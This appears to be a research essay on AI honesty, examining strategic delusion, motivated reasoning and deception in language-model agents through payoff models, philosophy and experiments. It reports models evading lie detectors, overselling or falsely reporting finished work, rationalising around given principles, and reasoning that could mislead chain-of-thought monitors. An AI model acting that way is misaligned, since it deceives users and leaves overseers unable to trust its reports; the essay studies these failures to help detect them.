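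The study also measured the beliefs that models expressed in their reasoning, which may differ from what guides their actions. It concerned entrenchment rather than wishes, and its score can miss wishful thinking entirely. If an agent's wishes multiply the odds it gives two claims by 6, a probability of 0.2 rises to 0.6 and a probability of 0.8 rises to 0.96. The claim it doubted gained 0.40 and the claim it favoured gained only 0.16, so the slope is negative and the agent appears to be the opposite of entrenched.

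To find wishful thinking, researchers would have to sort claims by whether the agent would want them to be true, then compare the average change in its confidence for each group. Honest reasoning from a fair starting point should produce an average change of about zero in both. The starting point has to be fair because an agent that initially gave a claim a probability of 0.6 when it should have given 0.2 could handle all later evidence correctly and pass the test while still holding an inflated belief.

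## Does a rule of honesty alone reward convenient beliefs?

Training an agent never to say what it doesn't believe might not remove the need for belief-level norms, even if the developer counts on the rest of its training to keep its beliefs accurate. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, gives two reasons: a sincere agent can still be careless, and enforcing honesty might itself make an agent's beliefs worse.

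### Strategic delusion and negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues call the more surprising problem strategic delusion, which means coming to hold a false belief because holding it lets one sincerely say something advantageous. The argument has four steps:

1. An honesty rule penalises a system for stating what it doesn't believe.
2. The system can avoid the penalty by changing what it states or by changing what it believes.
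3. If a false statement earns a reward, changing the statement gives up the reward, while changing the belief keeps it.
4. In such cases, then, the rule and the reward together favour the false belief.

Training can produce convenient beliefs without the system planning to form them. Suppose graders reward a coding agent for reporting that its fix works and use a lie detector to punish reports it doesn't believe. An agent that dismisses failed tests will collect the reward more often than one that takes them seriously, so training will strengthen the habit of dismissing them.

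A system may become deluded by accident, but Evans and colleagues also worry that a developer could induce a false belief on purpose and deploy the system where that belief badly misleads users while causing the system itself little trouble. A system that could edit its own beliefs might even adopt a falsehood just before stating it and drop it afterwards.

A study of a different kind of consistency shows how the second step can work in practice. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that its descriptions of how it handles requests would match how it actually handles them. They measured the match with a single score, which they could raise by adjusting either the descriptions or the behaviour. When they adjusted the descriptions, another model that read them improved from 36 to 92 per cent at predicting refusals. When they adjusted the behaviour, the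 trained model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent.

Pres and colleagues could train on either the model's descriptions or its replies and leave the other alone, because the model wrote them as separate pieces of text. A developer who rewards agreement between statements and beliefs would like to leave the beliefs alone. But a belief is not a separate piece of text, and adjustments that change what a model says may also change what it believes.

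The argument from negligent falsehoods is simpler. An honest system can sincerely state something it should have recognised as probably false. Evans and colleagues would judge whether it should have by considering what information the system had, how well AI of its time understood the subject, and what standard of evidence applies in that field. They would not consider why it made the statement. The biased agent had the failed test and knew how to read it, so its report that the fix works is negligent. The same report might not be negligent if no test covered the bug.

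This second argument is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the narrow definition of honesty. But it shows only that an honesty rule leaves something out, and a developer could fix that by adding another rule. Strategic delusion is more worrying because it suggests that enforcing honesty more strictly could make matters worse.

### A payoff model

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for falsely claiming that its fix works. A detector catches half of its lies, and each lie it catches costs the agent 50. If the agent sincerely believes the claim, it passes the detector, but acting on the false belief costs 3, perhaps because it goes on to build on broken code. Saying nothing scores 0. The expected scores are then:

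- Lying: 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −15
- Sincere error: 10 − 3 = 7

If we add a penalty of 50 for any false statement, whatever the speaker believed, and checkers catch half of those too, the expected payoff from sincere error falls to 7 − 0.5 × 50 = −18.

| | No rule | Penalty for lies | Penalties for lies and for falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 10 | −15 | −40 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sincere error | 7 | 7 | −18 |

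With no rule, the agent does best by lying, and it would lose 3 points by believing its own lie. Once a rule penalizes lies, the agent does best by believing the falsehood.

A better lie detector would not help, because even if it caught every lie, so that lying scored −40, sincere error would still score 7. Even a poor detector creates the problem, because once it catches more than 6 per cent of lies, the expected penalty exceeds 3 points and sincere error scores higher than lying.

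The penalty for falsehoods removes the incentive if checkers catch more than 14 per cent of them, since 0.14 × 50 = 7. It only slightly lowers a careful agent's expected score. If a correct report also earns 10, an agent whose fix has a 95 per cent chance of working can expect 10 − 0.05 × (25 + 3) = 8.6 from reporting that it works. But the incentive returns where claims are hard to check. If checkers catch only 5 per cent of falsehoods, a sincere error has an expected score of 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, which is again higher than the score for silence. Detection rates could easily be this low in scientific research, where a false claim may survive for years.

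The penalty also has to take effect before the agent forms its belief, because an agent that already believes its fix works doesn't expect a penalty for saying so. The score of −18 can discourage the false belief only through training, or by giving the agent a reason to investigate before it reaches a conclusion.

These results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that rewards can change the agent's beliefs. If they can't, the agent can only lie or stay silent, and the honesty rule works as intended. Another is that an agent with accurate beliefs has no honest option better than silence. Suppose it could get a reward of 8 by reporting, "One test failed and I haven't rerun it." That is more than the 7 it would get from sincere error, so a developer might remove much of the pressure toward convenient beliefs by giving high rewards for candid reports of failure.

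It also matters that the agent loses little by acting on the false belief. An agent that believes its fix works may rely on it many times. If the belief spoils four later decisions and each loses 3 points, sincere error scores 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent should stay silent. Strategic delusion is therefore most likely where stating a belief earns rewards but holding it has little effect on the rest of the system's work. A sales assistant's false belief about a laptop's battery is more likely to arise this way than a coding agent's false belief about code it has to keep using.

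### Self-deception in people

Evolutionary biologists have made a similar argument about people. In his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Robert Trivers suggested that if animals often deceive one another, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception. This will then favour some self-deception, because an animal that doesn't know it is deceiving others can't give itself away. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops the idea and argues that self-deceivers also avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and that others may punish them less if the truth comes out.

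Some experiments support this. Schwardmann and van der Weele, in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a difficult mental task and then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people became more confident in their performance than the rest, even when they reported their beliefs privately. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated themselves more when they expected to persuade others. When offered information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. An earlier field study, *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated people who overrated themselves. This is weaker evidence, since people might overrate themselves because others already do.

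Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the theory of self-deception where an audience is trying to detect deception, but thinks psychologists apply it too freely elsewhere. They often say, for example, that people are overoptimistic because optimism motivates them. Pinker replies that changing the rule for acting on a belief would be better than changing the belief. Someone who always dresses too warmly should put on her sweater at a lower temperature. If she instead adjusts her thermometer to read five degrees too high, she will dress correctly but leave her potted plants out in a frost, because she uses the same reading for both decisions.

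Pinker's criticism doesn't rule out strategic delusion in AI, because an honesty rule enforced with a lie detector provides the kind of audience his argument requires. But the frozen plants are a reason to expect an agent to lose more than 3 points by holding false beliefs. An agent that needs encouragement to persist with a difficult bug can lower the minimum chance of success at which it keeps trying, without inflating its estimate of that chance. An inflated estimate would also distort its reports and its choice of what to build next.

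Pinker also says that self-deception, unlike simple error, requires two representations, one of them accurate, and that the part of the mind with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. An AI system with this structure could avoid most of the harm of delusion by acting on the accurate representation and speaking from the inaccurate one. But it would then hardly count as believing the falsehood, since a belief guides action as well as speech. It would be closer to a liar that the detector fails to catch. A system that really is deluded would act on its false belief and suffer at least some of the harm that results.

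*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the evolutionary theory to AI. It argues that even an AI that could assert only what it believed might come to seem more benevolent than it is, and believe that false impression itself. The comparison is reasonable because training, like evolution, keeps what succeeds. But the experiments showing that beliefs bend under this pressure were done on people, and a language model's beliefs might be easier or harder to bend.

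### Snooper Cooper

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, who blame strategic delusion on the narrow definition of honesty, reply with the case of a detective, Snooper Cooper, who wants secret information from a flat-earth society. The society tests new members with a very accurate lie detector, and Cooper is unable to lie or mislead. So he takes a pill that makes him believe that the earth is flat until the meeting ends. He sincerely says that it is, passes the test and learns the secret, and after the meeting his old beliefs return.

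Considered alone, Cooper's statement is honest, because he is cooperating with his listeners when he makes it. But it is also part of a plan to deceive them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that one action can fit several descriptions. A man pumping water may also be poisoning the household that drinks it, and he does so intentionally if he could give that as his reason for pumping. Cooper could not have said during the meeting that he was deceiving the society, but he could have said so before he took the pill and can do so once it wears off. The whole sequence is therefore a dishonest act, and an agent trained to always act honestly would never have taken the pill.

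This seems right about Cooper, and it would apply equally to an AI system that edited its own beliefs to pass a test. It also seems right about a developer who deliberately trains a sales assistant to overrate a laptop. She plans to deceive customers, so she is dishonest, even though the assistant is not.

This argument doesn't work when training distorts a belief by accident. Suppose the coding agent dismisses failed tests only because agents that did so scored better. Neither the agent nor its developer ever planned to deceive the programmer, so the agent's sincere report isn't part of a larger dishonest act.

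Nejati-Mehr and colleagues recognise that beliefs can also become biased unconsciously, as Suze's did about her friend's music. But they fault her because she knows she tends to flatter people, whereas a model may have no evidence of its own bias.

They could appeal instead to their basic definition, which ties dishonesty to objective reasons for distrust. The agent might count as dishonest on that definition, since a fully informed bystander would surely warn the programmer about an agent trained this way. They also allow that dishonesty can be blameless. But they describe dishonesty in speech as an intentional failure to cooperate, and nobody here intended such a failure. If being unreliable were enough to make a speaker dishonest, the general in their example, who sincerely trusts a useless oracle, would be dishonest too, and they say she is not.

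The reply also faces a practical difficulty, because it concerns what honesty is, whereas Evans and colleagues are concerned with what training rewards. To train for honesty in the broad sense, a developer needs graders who can recognise when it is missing. For a system like Cooper, graders could look for the plan, perhaps in its chain of thought. For a belief that training has distorted, they would have to examine how the agent handled its evidence, and they would then be enforcing a belief-level norm, even if they called it honesty.

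### Laskowski's argument that honest AI is aligned

N. G. Laskowski defends honesty more ambitiously. MINT's *Book Chapter*, a summary from a research group he is affiliated with, reports that he understands AI honesty as vindicating human expectations. He also draws on the ideal observer tradition in ethics, which roughly holds that what is right is what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reconstruct him as arguing that a system acts honestly when it meets the expectations that shared norms support, and that a system meeting those expectations is aligned.

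On this view, the biased agent seems to act dishonestly, because a programmer can reasonably expect it to read test results fairly. But under a definition that Laskowski published with Howard in 2026, an act is dishonest only if the agent is culpable for breaking the norm. It is hard to see how a model could be culpable for a habit it acquired in training, before it worked with the programmer. A rule of honesty in that sense would again fail to cover beliefs that training had biased by accident.

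Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object that honesty is only one value among many. If a murderer asks whether his intended victim is hiding in your basement, you should lie, so a system that always chose honesty would sometimes do wrong. Laskowski could answer that no norm entitles the murderer to the truth, so the lie isn't dishonest. He already stretches the concept of dishonesty to cover a chatbot that told a man in crisis something true but dangerous.

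The more of ethics we count as part of honesty, the more plausible it becomes that an honest AI is aligned. But the claim becomes less useful to a developer, who would still have to work out what all the included norms require. If they include norms about weighing evidence, the developer needs rules for the AI's beliefs as well as its assertions.

### Evidence from trained models

There is little evidence that honesty rules cause false beliefs in real models, and none of it is direct. The clearest evidence that rewards can encourage false statements comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for satisfying users. Users asked for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about that feature. When the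 assistant had none, it said the product had the feature 20.9 per cent of the time before the training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers. The models' claims changed more than their beliefs. The researchers concluded that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

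This result is little evidence against strategic delusion, because the training, as described, included no penalty for lying. In the payoff model, lying then scores 10 and sincere error only 7, so we should expect the claims to change and the beliefs to stay mostly the same. The experiment didn't test what would happen to the beliefs if lying were heavily penalized.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) penalized detected lies, with rewards of −1 for a detected lie, 1 for the truth and 2 for an undetected lie. Some models became honest, while others kept deceiving and evaded the detector. Cundy and Gleave didn't test whether the models' beliefs had changed. The payoff model omits evasion, which may be easier for an AI to learn than a new belief.

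Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that lie probes mostly missed small models trained to justify their hostile replies, but he supplied the justifications himself, so this doesn't show that an honesty rule would lead a model to invent its own. In other experiments, models rationalised behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, which makes it more plausible that training can distort reasoning in this way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, in ordinary use, AI systems often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This behaviour doesn't distinguish the lying agent from the biased agent, since both would do it.

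A more direct test would train two copies of the same coding agent. Researchers would reward both for reporting that their fixes work, but penalise only one when a lie detector flags its report. Each copy would then choose which of its fixes to build on, in a task where reporting success earns nothing and building on a broken fix loses points. If the penalised copy built on more broken fixes than the other, that would be good evidence that the honesty rule had made its beliefs less accurate. If it chose just as well but still reported that broken fixes worked, it would probably have learned to evade the detector.

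## Is motivated reasoning a different failure from deception?

In the payoff model, an agent could collect a reward for a false report either by lying or by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer needs to tell these apart only if they are different failures, which she could detect and correct separately. Everyday language suggests that they might be the same. We say that people who talk themselves into a convenient belief are lying to themselves, as if motivated reasoning were deception in which the liar and the victim are the same person.

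### Five routes to the same false report

Deception means causing, or trying to cause, someone to believe something the deceiver does not believe. The standard view in philosophy, as Williams and colleagues describe it, adds that the deceiver must do this intentionally, which excludes accidents. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, recalls mistakenly telling his son that the boy's keys were on a desk. He deceived his son in one dictionary sense, because he caused a false belief, but he believed it too and had no wish to mislead anyone.

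Motivated reasoning means searching for or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has a stake in. The definition doesn't depend on what the reasoner tells other people, and the conclusion may be true.

Suppose a coding agent reports "the fix works" when the fix is broken. It may have lied to the programmer, or its reasoning may have been biased because it was close to finishing. It may have made an honest error, because it reran every test it had and none of them covered the bug. It may have been negligent, skimming the log too quickly to notice the failed test. Or it may have written "the fix works" because reports usually end that way, without considering whether it was true.

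Negligence overlaps with motivated reasoning, since the biased agent's report is also negligent by the standard in *Truthful AI*. But an agent that just skims will overlook passes as well as failures, while a biased agent overlooks mostly failures and may work hard to explain them away.

The agent that never considered the question resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, calls a bullshitter. One of his examples is a woman who says she feels like a run-over dog. She has only the vaguest idea how such a dog feels, and her fault is that she isn't trying to describe her feelings accurately. A bullshitter hides the fact that he doesn't care whether what he says is true. Unlike a liar, who has to think he knows the truth in order to lead people away from it, he needs no view about the truth and may say something true by chance.

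A bullshitter deceives people by passing himself off as someone trying to get things right. He may also deceive them about the subject, since he gets them to believe something he has no belief about. The biased agent does neither, because it believes its report and cares enough about the truth to need a reason for dismissing the failed test. A bullshitting agent wouldn't call the failure a fluke, because it wouldn't have checked whether the test failed.

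### How people reason towards what they want

That need for a reason is central to the best-known account of motivated reasoning in people. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular one. Kunda proposed that people with directional goals still try to be rational, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". They don't notice that they searched their memories selectively, or that with a different goal they might have built a case for the opposite conclusion.

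In one of her studies, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced than light ones. If heavy consumers had doubted the article because they knew more about caffeine, the men among them should have been sceptical too. When another article described the danger as fairly mild, the difference among women disappeared.

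People also demand more proof of what they don't want to hear. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies that used different methods, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Each side found more fault with the study it disagreed with, complaining of small samples or missing controls, and then held its original view more strongly. Kunda grants that this might not be motivated, since a study that contradicts what you already believe can reasonably seem less plausible. She argues that to show a goal is biasing people, researchers should give the same evidence to people with opposite goals, or opposite evidence to people with the same goal.

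The bias has limits. When researchers led students to think that introverts do better academically, the students recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, but the extraverts still described themselves as extraverts. Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They can also be both thorough and biased. In a later caffeine study, readers threatened by the results rated the methods as weaker than other readers did, but still recognised which parts of the study were strong.

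Kunda suggests that this could happen because people who want something to be true may start by asking whether it is true, and people testing an idea tend to look for evidence that fits it. An agent close to finishing might ask, "Could this failure be a fluke?" and find several reasons to think so, whereas asking "Could this failure be real?" would have led it to reasons for that instead. The stake need only affect which question the agent asks, because the ordinary habit of looking for confirming evidence then biases the answer.

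### Whether self-deceivers know the truth

Kunda's account leaves open whether people who engage in motivated reasoning still know the truth. If they do, they believe something that contradicts what they say, as liars do, and the case for treating motivated reasoning and deception as separate failures is weaker.

Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers know the truth, or at least know what they ought to believe. For example, a man might believe on good evidence that his wife is unfaithful and, because of that belief, set out to convince himself that she is faithful, perhaps just by turning his attention away from the evidence. On Davidson's definition, which Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception* quotes in full, the man still holds his original belief when he succeeds.

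The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains two puzzles that this kind of view raises: how the husband could believe both that his wife is faithful and that she isn't, and how he could fall for a trick he is knowingly playing on himself. Davidson replied that a mind can keep two such beliefs apart, so the husband never combines them into the belief that she both is and isn't faithful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he compared this divided mind to a brain with "a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy".

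Mele thinks that the puzzles arise only because philosophers model self-deception too closely on deceiving somebody else. He proposes four conditions that are jointly enough for it:

1. The person acquires a false belief.
2. Her motives bias how she treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, in the ordinary way.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite.

A motivated reasoner need not know the truth at any point or intend to fool herself. In one of Mele's examples, a scholar whose article has been rejected reads the referees' entirely fair criticisms and concludes that the referees misunderstood him. In another, a historian who hopes that Plato shared her views finds obscure passages that support this and misses obvious ones that don't. The biased agent resembles the scholar, because it had the failed test result and explained it away. An agent that never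 ran the tests most likely to fail would resemble the historian.

Davidson's defenders can point to how self-deceivers behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher and ignores an email headed "your class performance". She seems to know what to avoid because she knows what it will tell her. Mele replies that a suspicion would explain this just as well. Lynch (2012) similarly argues, in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, that we should describe self-deceivers as having an unwarranted degree of conviction. Suppose Ellen's evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that she is passing, but she has talked herself into a credence of 0.6. She can sincerely say that she is passing and still dread the email, because she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she is failing.

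Experiments haven't settled the dispute. Gur and Sackheim found that people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voices still showed physical responses, such as changes in the skin, that usually accompany recognition. They took this as evidence of a hidden true belief. Mele objects that the body may react to a voice before the person has formed any belief about it, conscious or unconscious. A researcher who treats a trace of the truth in a model's activations as evidence of belief faces the same objection.

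An AI system could deceive itself in the way Davidson describes, where the agent still knows better at some level, but the kind Mele describes looks easier for training to produce. Reinforcement could strengthen an agent's habit of dismissing failed tests even if the agent never concluded that its fix was broken. A developer therefore can't assume that a biased agent also holds an accurate belief that she could find.

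### Where the two come apart

If Mele is right, a deceiver needs someone to deceive and must not believe what she wants them to believe, while a motivated reasoner needs no audience and does believe the conclusion. Suppose the biased agent works overnight with nobody reading its output, dismisses the failed test and deletes the old version of the code. It has misjudged its evidence without telling anyone anything. The lying agent would have nobody to lie to, and would presumably keep the old version. Kunda's dispassionate observer doesn't count as an audience, because people only imagine this observer while satisfying themselves.

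A lie detector that compares what an agent says with what it believes should catch the lying agent and miss the biased one. Whether it catches a self-deceived agent may depend on whether Davidson or Mele is right about self-deception. Mele points out that a hidden true belief might produce the same signs as lying, which would undermine the advantage that Trivers saw in self-deception. By the same reasoning, an agent that deceived itself in Davidson's way might still set off a lie detector, but an agent that deceived itself in Mele's way would have no contrary belief to detect.

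Penalties for lying should also deter the lying agent but not the biased one, whose bias they might even favour, as the argument about strategic delusion suggests.

The motivated reasoner also acts on its own false belief. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who ignores signs that her business will fail, insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan. A dishonest businesswoman could tell her investors the same thing, but she wouldn't put her own savings into the company. Likewise, the biased agent builds its next changes on a broken fix that the lying agent works around. As a result, people may discover the biased agent's mistakes sooner, but those mistakes also spread to work it never reports on.

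### Where the line blurs

Motivated reasoning and deception may differ less than this suggests, since the same reward may produce both. The Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that people reason this way when reinforcement reaches the processes that form their beliefs. Being mauled by a lion should teach you to avoid places with lions, but a visual system that learned from reward in the same way would learn not to recognise lions, because recognising one is unpleasant. The post speculates that brains mostly protect perception from this kind of learning but do so less well in novel situations, such as when someone who fears she is behind on her taxes avoids opening her budgeting program. Language models may have even less protection, because a model writes its reasoning and its report in the same way and training can adjust both.

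A shared cause doesn't make motivated reasoning and deception the same failure. Smoking causes both heart disease and lung cancer, but doctors still need to know which one a patient has. The objection is partly right, because removing the shared cause can reduce both failures, just as quitting smoking reduces the risk of both diseases. A developer who stops rewarding false reports of success may not need to know which failure the rewards were producing. If she can't remove those rewards, usually because her graders can't tell false reports from true ones, she does need to know.

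Some agents seem to move from one failure to the other. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents in situations where honesty conflicted with confidentiality and with completing the task. Twenty agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and then made it anyway. Before making the claim, 18 of them argued away their doubt, and 12 of those 18 ended up treating the claim as true. If an agent still half-believed the claim was false when making it, there may be no clear answer to whether it lied.

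An agent could also mislead a later version of itself. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, expecting to have forgotten the truth by the time he reads it. A coding agent could write "all tests pass" in its notes, knowing it is false, and then start a new session with only those notes to go on. If it then reported that the tests pass, it would be sincere and, given the notes, reasonable, but its report would rest on the earlier lie.

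These cases are easier to describe one step at a time. The agents in *Trilemma* began with an accurate view, reasoned badly about it and then sent a false message. A developer can train against the bad reasoning even if she can't decide whether the message was a lie. In the case involving the notes, she can train against the false entry.

The objection that a biased agent may mislead its monitor is harder to answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a study of models trained on human preferences, warns that reasoning which appears genuine often aims at a predetermined outcome, and that future monitors may not be able to tell. Suppose the biased agent writes three plausible paragraphs about why the failed test was a fluke. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) defines strategic deception as reasoning that states the truth and then a deliberate choice to depart from it. A monitor looking for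 that would find nothing. It might well be persuaded, and would then be as badly misled as if the agent had lied.

Some definitions count this as deception. Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require the AI to have beliefs (Shkolnikov, 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). That definition is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, since she will release the same broken code either way.

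Deception and motivated reasoning can need different fixes. Making the chain of thought more faithful, so that it more closely reflects the reasoning that produces the answer, should help expose a liar that writes innocent reasoning to cover a different plan. It would do little about a biased agent, because that agent's excuses already are its reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* likewise treats faithfulness and motivated reasoning as independent. But if an agent writes its excuses only when a monitor is reading, and acts on an accurate view throughout, the excuses are part of a lie.

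A developer can distinguish motivated reasoning from deception by finding where the failed test stopped having an effect. This works even if models have no determinate beliefs, in which case a sceptic might say there is no fact about whether a report was sincere. Some philosophers hold that even people who deceive themselves are in between believing and not believing.

### Tests that could tell them apart

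A single false report is weak evidence of any of these failures. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to trading. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, which looks like deceit, but the system doesn't choose the denial for what it achieves. A more informative test is to compare how often a system makes false statements that benefit it with how often it makes false statements that don't. Denying a real trade protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If the system makes both errors equally often, the benefit probably isn't the reason for them.

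An error that depends on whether it brings an advantage could still be either a lie or a biased belief. Four further tests help tell these apart and identify an agent that was only working from an accepted premise.

Researchers can first remove the agent's stake by giving a fresh copy of it the same log as part of somebody else's project. This test can rule out incompetence, but it can't distinguish the lying agent from the biased one, because both should read the log correctly.

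Researchers can distinguish a lying agent from a biased one by changing its audience. After the agent has read the log, they could tell it that the programmer has already seen the failed test, or ask for an estimate that doesn't affect its reward. A lying agent would no longer have a reason to lie, while a biased agent should repeat what it said before. The timing matters because, according to Kunda, people who expect to justify their judgments to others reason more carefully, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. If researchers announce the new audience before the agent reads the log, they may reduce its bias and mistake a biased agent for a liar.

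They can also change the evidence and watch what the agent does. For example, they could make the test fail ten times out of ten and let the agent choose between building on its fix and going back to the old code. The lying agent will probably have avoided relying on the fix from the start. If Kunda's account carries over to models, the biased agent will probably rely on the fix while the evidence is mixed and give it up when no plausible excuse remains.

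The last test is to reward accuracy. A liar already has an accurate estimate and only needs a reason to report it. The effect on a biased agent is harder to predict. When people judged research on capital punishment, telling them to be objective did not reduce their bias, but the bias disappeared when they were asked to consider what they would have thought if the study had found the opposite. Bias may also weaken when errors have serious consequences. Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception* gives the example of a driver who hears frightening noises from his brakes on a steep mountain road. He is unlikely to persuade himself that nothing is wrong, however much he wants that to be true.

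| Test | Liar | Motivated reasoner | Agent working from an accepted premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fresh copy the same log with nothing at stake | Says the fix is probably broken | Says the fix is probably broken | Says the fix is probably broken, if nobody has told it to assume otherwise |
| After it has read the log, ask for an audience it gains nothing by misleading | Admits that the fix is probably broken | Repeats that the fix works | Says that it was only assuming the fix works |
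| Make the failure unmistakable and watch what it builds on | Avoided relying on the fix all along, whatever it reported | Relied on the fix at first, but stops when it runs out of excuses | May go on relying on the fix until someone withdraws the premise, though its estimate falls |
| Reward accurate estimates | The error disappears at once | The error may persist, especially if the reward comes after it has read the log | Gives an accurate estimate but may still act on the premise |

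These predictions apply to clear cases. A liar that suspects a test could tell every audience the same story, but it would find the third test harder to fake, because it would have to build on code it knows is broken. A bullshitter would probably tell each audience whatever seemed to suit that audience, and a reward for accuracy might lead it to read the log for the first time.

With enough cases, a developer could estimate how common each failure is. Suppose an agent tells programmers that 40 out of 100 broken fixes work. When she later asks it for estimates that don't affect its reward, it says that 25 work. A fresh copy with nothing at stake says that 10 do. Roughly 10 of the false reports are then ordinary mistakes, 15 come from motivated reasoning, and 15 look like lies. This assumes that her question removes the motive to lie without changing what the agent believes, which may be hard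 to arrange. An agent that was only assuming its fixes worked would also seem to be lying, so she should ask what it was taking for granted before she penalises it.

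## Experiments on motivated reasoning in language models

Researchers have looked for motivated reasoning in language models by rewarding a choice and then forbidding it, by hinting at an answer, and by assigning the model a persona. In each kind of experiment, a model can argue for a conclusion that it would otherwise reject or that its instructions rule out.

Such a result could mean that the model has come to believe its conclusion, or that it still believes something else and has changed only what it says. The model may also have settled on an answer first and then written reasons for it, which it may or may not believe. It matters which explanation an experiment supports, because a developer who knew that only the model's statements had changed might need no more than a rule against lying.

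Most models in these studies are small, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Leading commercial systems are much larger and may behave differently.

### Rewarding a choice and then forbidding it

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll used reinforcement to give Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, preferences that it would later have to override. They trained five versions. One learned to comply with harmful requests. Two others chose between a gamble and a guaranteed middling outcome, and one learned to recommend the gamble while the other learned to recommend the guarantee. The last two chose between a reward now and a larger one later, and one learned to prefer the immediate reward while the other learned to prefer waiting. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the training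 procedure pushed it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest.

Howe and Carroll then tested each version on about 60 new prompts, adding a short list of principles opposed to what it had learned. For instance, the version that preferred gambles was told to favour security over potential gains. Before answering, the models reasoned in a section that they were told the user would not see. As training went on, all five followed the principles less often and wrote more strained reasoning to justify breaking them. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help to combat racism.

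In a less dramatic example, a model's principles required it to recommend whichever option had the greatest long-term benefit, but it had learned to prefer immediate rewards and recommended one instead. It misread a principle about giving helpful information as support for this choice. It then played down the principle about long-term value, writing of the later reward, "I may not even need it in a year." Each step sounds reasonable, but the model was looking for a way around an instruction that plainly applied.

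To measure this, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them scored 50 examples by hand, all from the eighth round of a single setting. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. When scores of 1 and 2 counted as genuine and the rest as motivated, agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

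The judge still makes mistakes, such as giving the argument about the immediate reward a 1. It could also err in the opposite direction, by treating disobedience as a sign of bias. A model might write, "The principles call for the guaranteed option, but the gamble is worth far more, so I recommend the gamble." This model would be disobedient, but it would have read the principles correctly and reasoned openly. In the experiment, fully genuine reasoning and obedience declined closely together, so it is hard to tell how much the judge's score depends on the quality of the reasoning and how much on the conclusion.

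The prompt is a bigger problem. In the four settings that didn't involve harmful requests, it told the model to say which option it wanted, explain how each principle supported that choice, and then explain how the choice fulfilled any principle it seemed to violate. A model that followed these instructions would rationalise whenever its preference conflicted with the principles. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the reasoning got worse over the ten rounds. But training may have changed only the model's preferences, while the prompt led the model to rationalise them. Howe and Carroll also tried stricter prompts that told the models to apply the principles directly. The models then obeyed more often, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training went on. This is better evidence that the models rationalise without being told to, although the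 trend was less smooth.

Training did not reward the excuses in those four settings. The reward depended on which option the model recommended and whether it used the right format. The principles appeared only after training, so the models never practised arguing around them. A strong preference and a general ability to argue were apparently enough to produce the excuses. Training may encourage motivated reasoning more directly when a rule is present and breaking it earns reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when it doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

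### Whether those models believed their excuses

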